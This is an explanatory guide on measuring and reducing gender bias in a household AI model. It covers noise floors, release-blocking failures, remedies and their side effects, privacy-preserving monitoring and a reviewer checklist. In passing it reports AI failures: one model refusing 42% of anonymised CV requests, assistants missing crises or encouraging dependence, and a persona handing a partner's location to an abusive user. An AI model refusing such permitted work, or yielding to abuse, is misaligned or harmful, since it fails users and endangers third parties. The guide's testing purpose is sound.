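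The team also needs to know how large a gap its procedure produces when nothing relevant has changed, which *Lost in Translation* (2026) calls the noise floor. The team could estimate this by comparing results for mothers called Emma with results for mothers called Olivia. If those results differ by four points, a five-point gap between mothers and fathers is very little evidence that the system treats them differently.

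Some failures should block release even if the average score is high. Madad, who works for the caregiving company GiveCare, proposes that a caregiving AI should score at least 70% overall and have no automatic failures, such as missing an explicit crisis or encouraging dependence. The test includes conversations of more than 20 turns because an assistant can start well and get worse. Among four models, DeepSeek Chat v3 had the best overall score, at 75.9%, but none of the four detected more than 44.8% of crises. For gendered care, an automatic failure might be an assistant that, as Grace, gives a partner's location to a user who insults it, but as Peter would have refused.

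### Remedies and their side effects

Telling a model to ignore gender is the easiest remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. Hoffstedde and colleagues gave five models 60 Japanese-style CVs under male and female names, in 43,200 requests across all conditions. The CVs scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale when they had women's names. An instruction to disregard the name and gender narrowed the gap by only about 0.02 points, which wasn't statistically significant. They tried only one wording, and another might work better. But Karvonen and Marks also found that instructions that seem to work in simple tests fail once the prompts contain realistic detail.

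Withholding gender works better where it is possible. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' experiment, removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap, which was almost inevitable because the male and female versions were then identical. However, GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

A home assistant's code can replace the adults' names with "Parent A" and "Parent B" when it consults the model and restore them afterwards, but words like "husband" or a gendered Italian adjective will still reveal gender. Converting speech to text doesn't solve the problem either. Ambilduke and colleagues found that models still gave stereotyped responses to female speakers when they had only a transcript, and that the responses were more stereotyped when the speaker's gender was stated. So the company should at least never label a request "female speaker".

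An assistant that asks about the family before advising doesn't have to guess, but users may then trust its advice too much. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or didn't ask clarifying questions. When it asked, people felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to miss errors in the part of the decision that the questions had covered. The experiment didn't measure gender bias, so it is still unclear how much asking reduces it. An assistant that asks who can collect Mia should show the reply next to its plan so that a parent can check whether they match.

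Further training changes the model itself. *Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of reducing gender bias in three small models. The results were uneven, and some methods made models perform much worse. On questions that gave too little information to answer, GenderAlign cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 75% to 35%. BiasEdit lowered Phi-4-mini's average score on three tests of general ability from 73% to 58%.

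Lan and colleagues' own method trains a small add-on so that the model gives much the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a stereotype. It preserved Phi-4-mini's general ability, partly because the add-on switches on only for requests that resemble a known stereotype. On a test where 50% is ideal, the share of stereotyped sentences to which Phi-4-mini assigned a higher probability fell modestly, from 59% to 56%. Qwen3 showed almost no bias in multiple-choice questions before training but scored 57.5% on the same sentence test, so teams should test a remedy in more than one format.

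Developers with access to a model's internals can also find the patterns of activity that correspond to gender and neutralise them while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks report that this reduced bias in all the hiring scenarios they tested. A company that rents a closed model can't use this method.

Any of these remedies can overcorrect. Chen and colleagues found far too many women in models' stories about jobs, and the forced choices in Guey and colleagues' study also leaned towards women. Testing only one outcome can also miss bias in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man, yet recommended lower pay for her. A family assistant that has overcorrected might send every nursery call to the father, so the team has to look for differences in both directions.

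For most home assistants, the best combination is to have code look up who does a task, ask when the record is empty, and withhold gender from the model when it is irrelevant to the answer. Training is worth adding if the company controls the model. After each change, the team should repeat the whole test, including the refusal counts.

### Watching the product in use

A test before release can't show what families will do with the product, so after release the company should track which settings people keep, who receives the reminders, and how often users abuse each persona.

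Testing the settings requires counting how often users switch voices, and the formula for defaults also uses these counts. Counting changes to warmth, authority and initiative in the same way would show whether people who start with Grace end up with a more deferential helper than those who start with Peter.

A company could find out within months whether a female voice attracts more abuse by comparing only users who had no preference and got a voice at random. Among users who chose their voice, Grace may get more insults than Peter because the people who chose Grace are ruder. The company should count households with at least one insult in a month rather than total insults, because a single furious user can produce hundreds. It should also record whether the assistant had just made a mistake.

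Reminders are the most sensitive data because they show how a family lives. The assistant can check on a device in the home whether one adult is handling far more than the couple agreed. The company needs only the share of homes where this happens, which it can learn without finding out whether it happens in any particular home.

Survey researchers call the method randomised response. Each assistant tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports truthfully whether the work has drifted. On tails it tosses again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. If the true share of homes with drift is *d*, the share reporting "yes" is

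0.5*d* + 0.25

If 40% of homes report "yes", then *d* is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5, or 30%. With 10,000 homes, the margin of error is about two percentage points. A "yes" from Sam and Alex's flat doesn't prove anything about them, because it may have come from the second coin.

This doesn't show whether the extra work goes to women. Guessing gender from names would be inaccurate and would create the kind of profile the company is trying to avoid. The company can instead invite a few thousand households to join a month-long study. Each adult would have to agree separately, could choose whether to state their gender, and could leave without telling the others. The company would store the answers apart from the accounts, publish no figure for a group of fewer than, say, 50 homes, and delete the data when the study ends. Volunteers may share work more evenly than other families, so the result is probably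 too optimistic.

The company also has to repeat the paired-prompt test whenever its supplier changes the model, because switching models could reverse the product's bias even if the company's own instructions stay the same. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten recent models to imagine who had written childish sentences such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" Mistral Small 4 attributed "boyish" sentences to girls more often than it attributed "girlish" ones to boys. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the opposite, and five models showed no significant difference.

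### A checklist for reviewers

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| **Definition** | The team has no written list of failures, or wrote it after seeing the results |
| **Households** | Every test family has one mother and one father |
| **Realism** | The team tested the bare model, without its personas, memory and household record |
| **Measures** | The report gives one overall "bias score", or counts refusals as fair answers |
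| **Sample** | A few hundred answers support a claim that no five-point difference exists |
| **Comparisons** | The report shows only the significant results, or doesn't say how many comparisons the team made |
| **Pass mark** | "Not significant" counts as a pass, or a good average hides a serious failure |
| **Both directions** | Nobody checked whether fathers now get harsher or less useful answers |
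| **Insults** | Grace gives way or apologises where Peter refuses |
| **Default voice** | Everyone starts with Grace, and the company cites her popularity as the reason |
| **Reminders** | A task with no named person goes to the mother or to whoever opened the account |
| **Remedy** | The only protection is an instruction to ignore gender |
| **Monitoring** | The company can't say how often work drifts to one adult, or it infers gender from names |
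| **Updates** | The supplier has changed the model since the last test |
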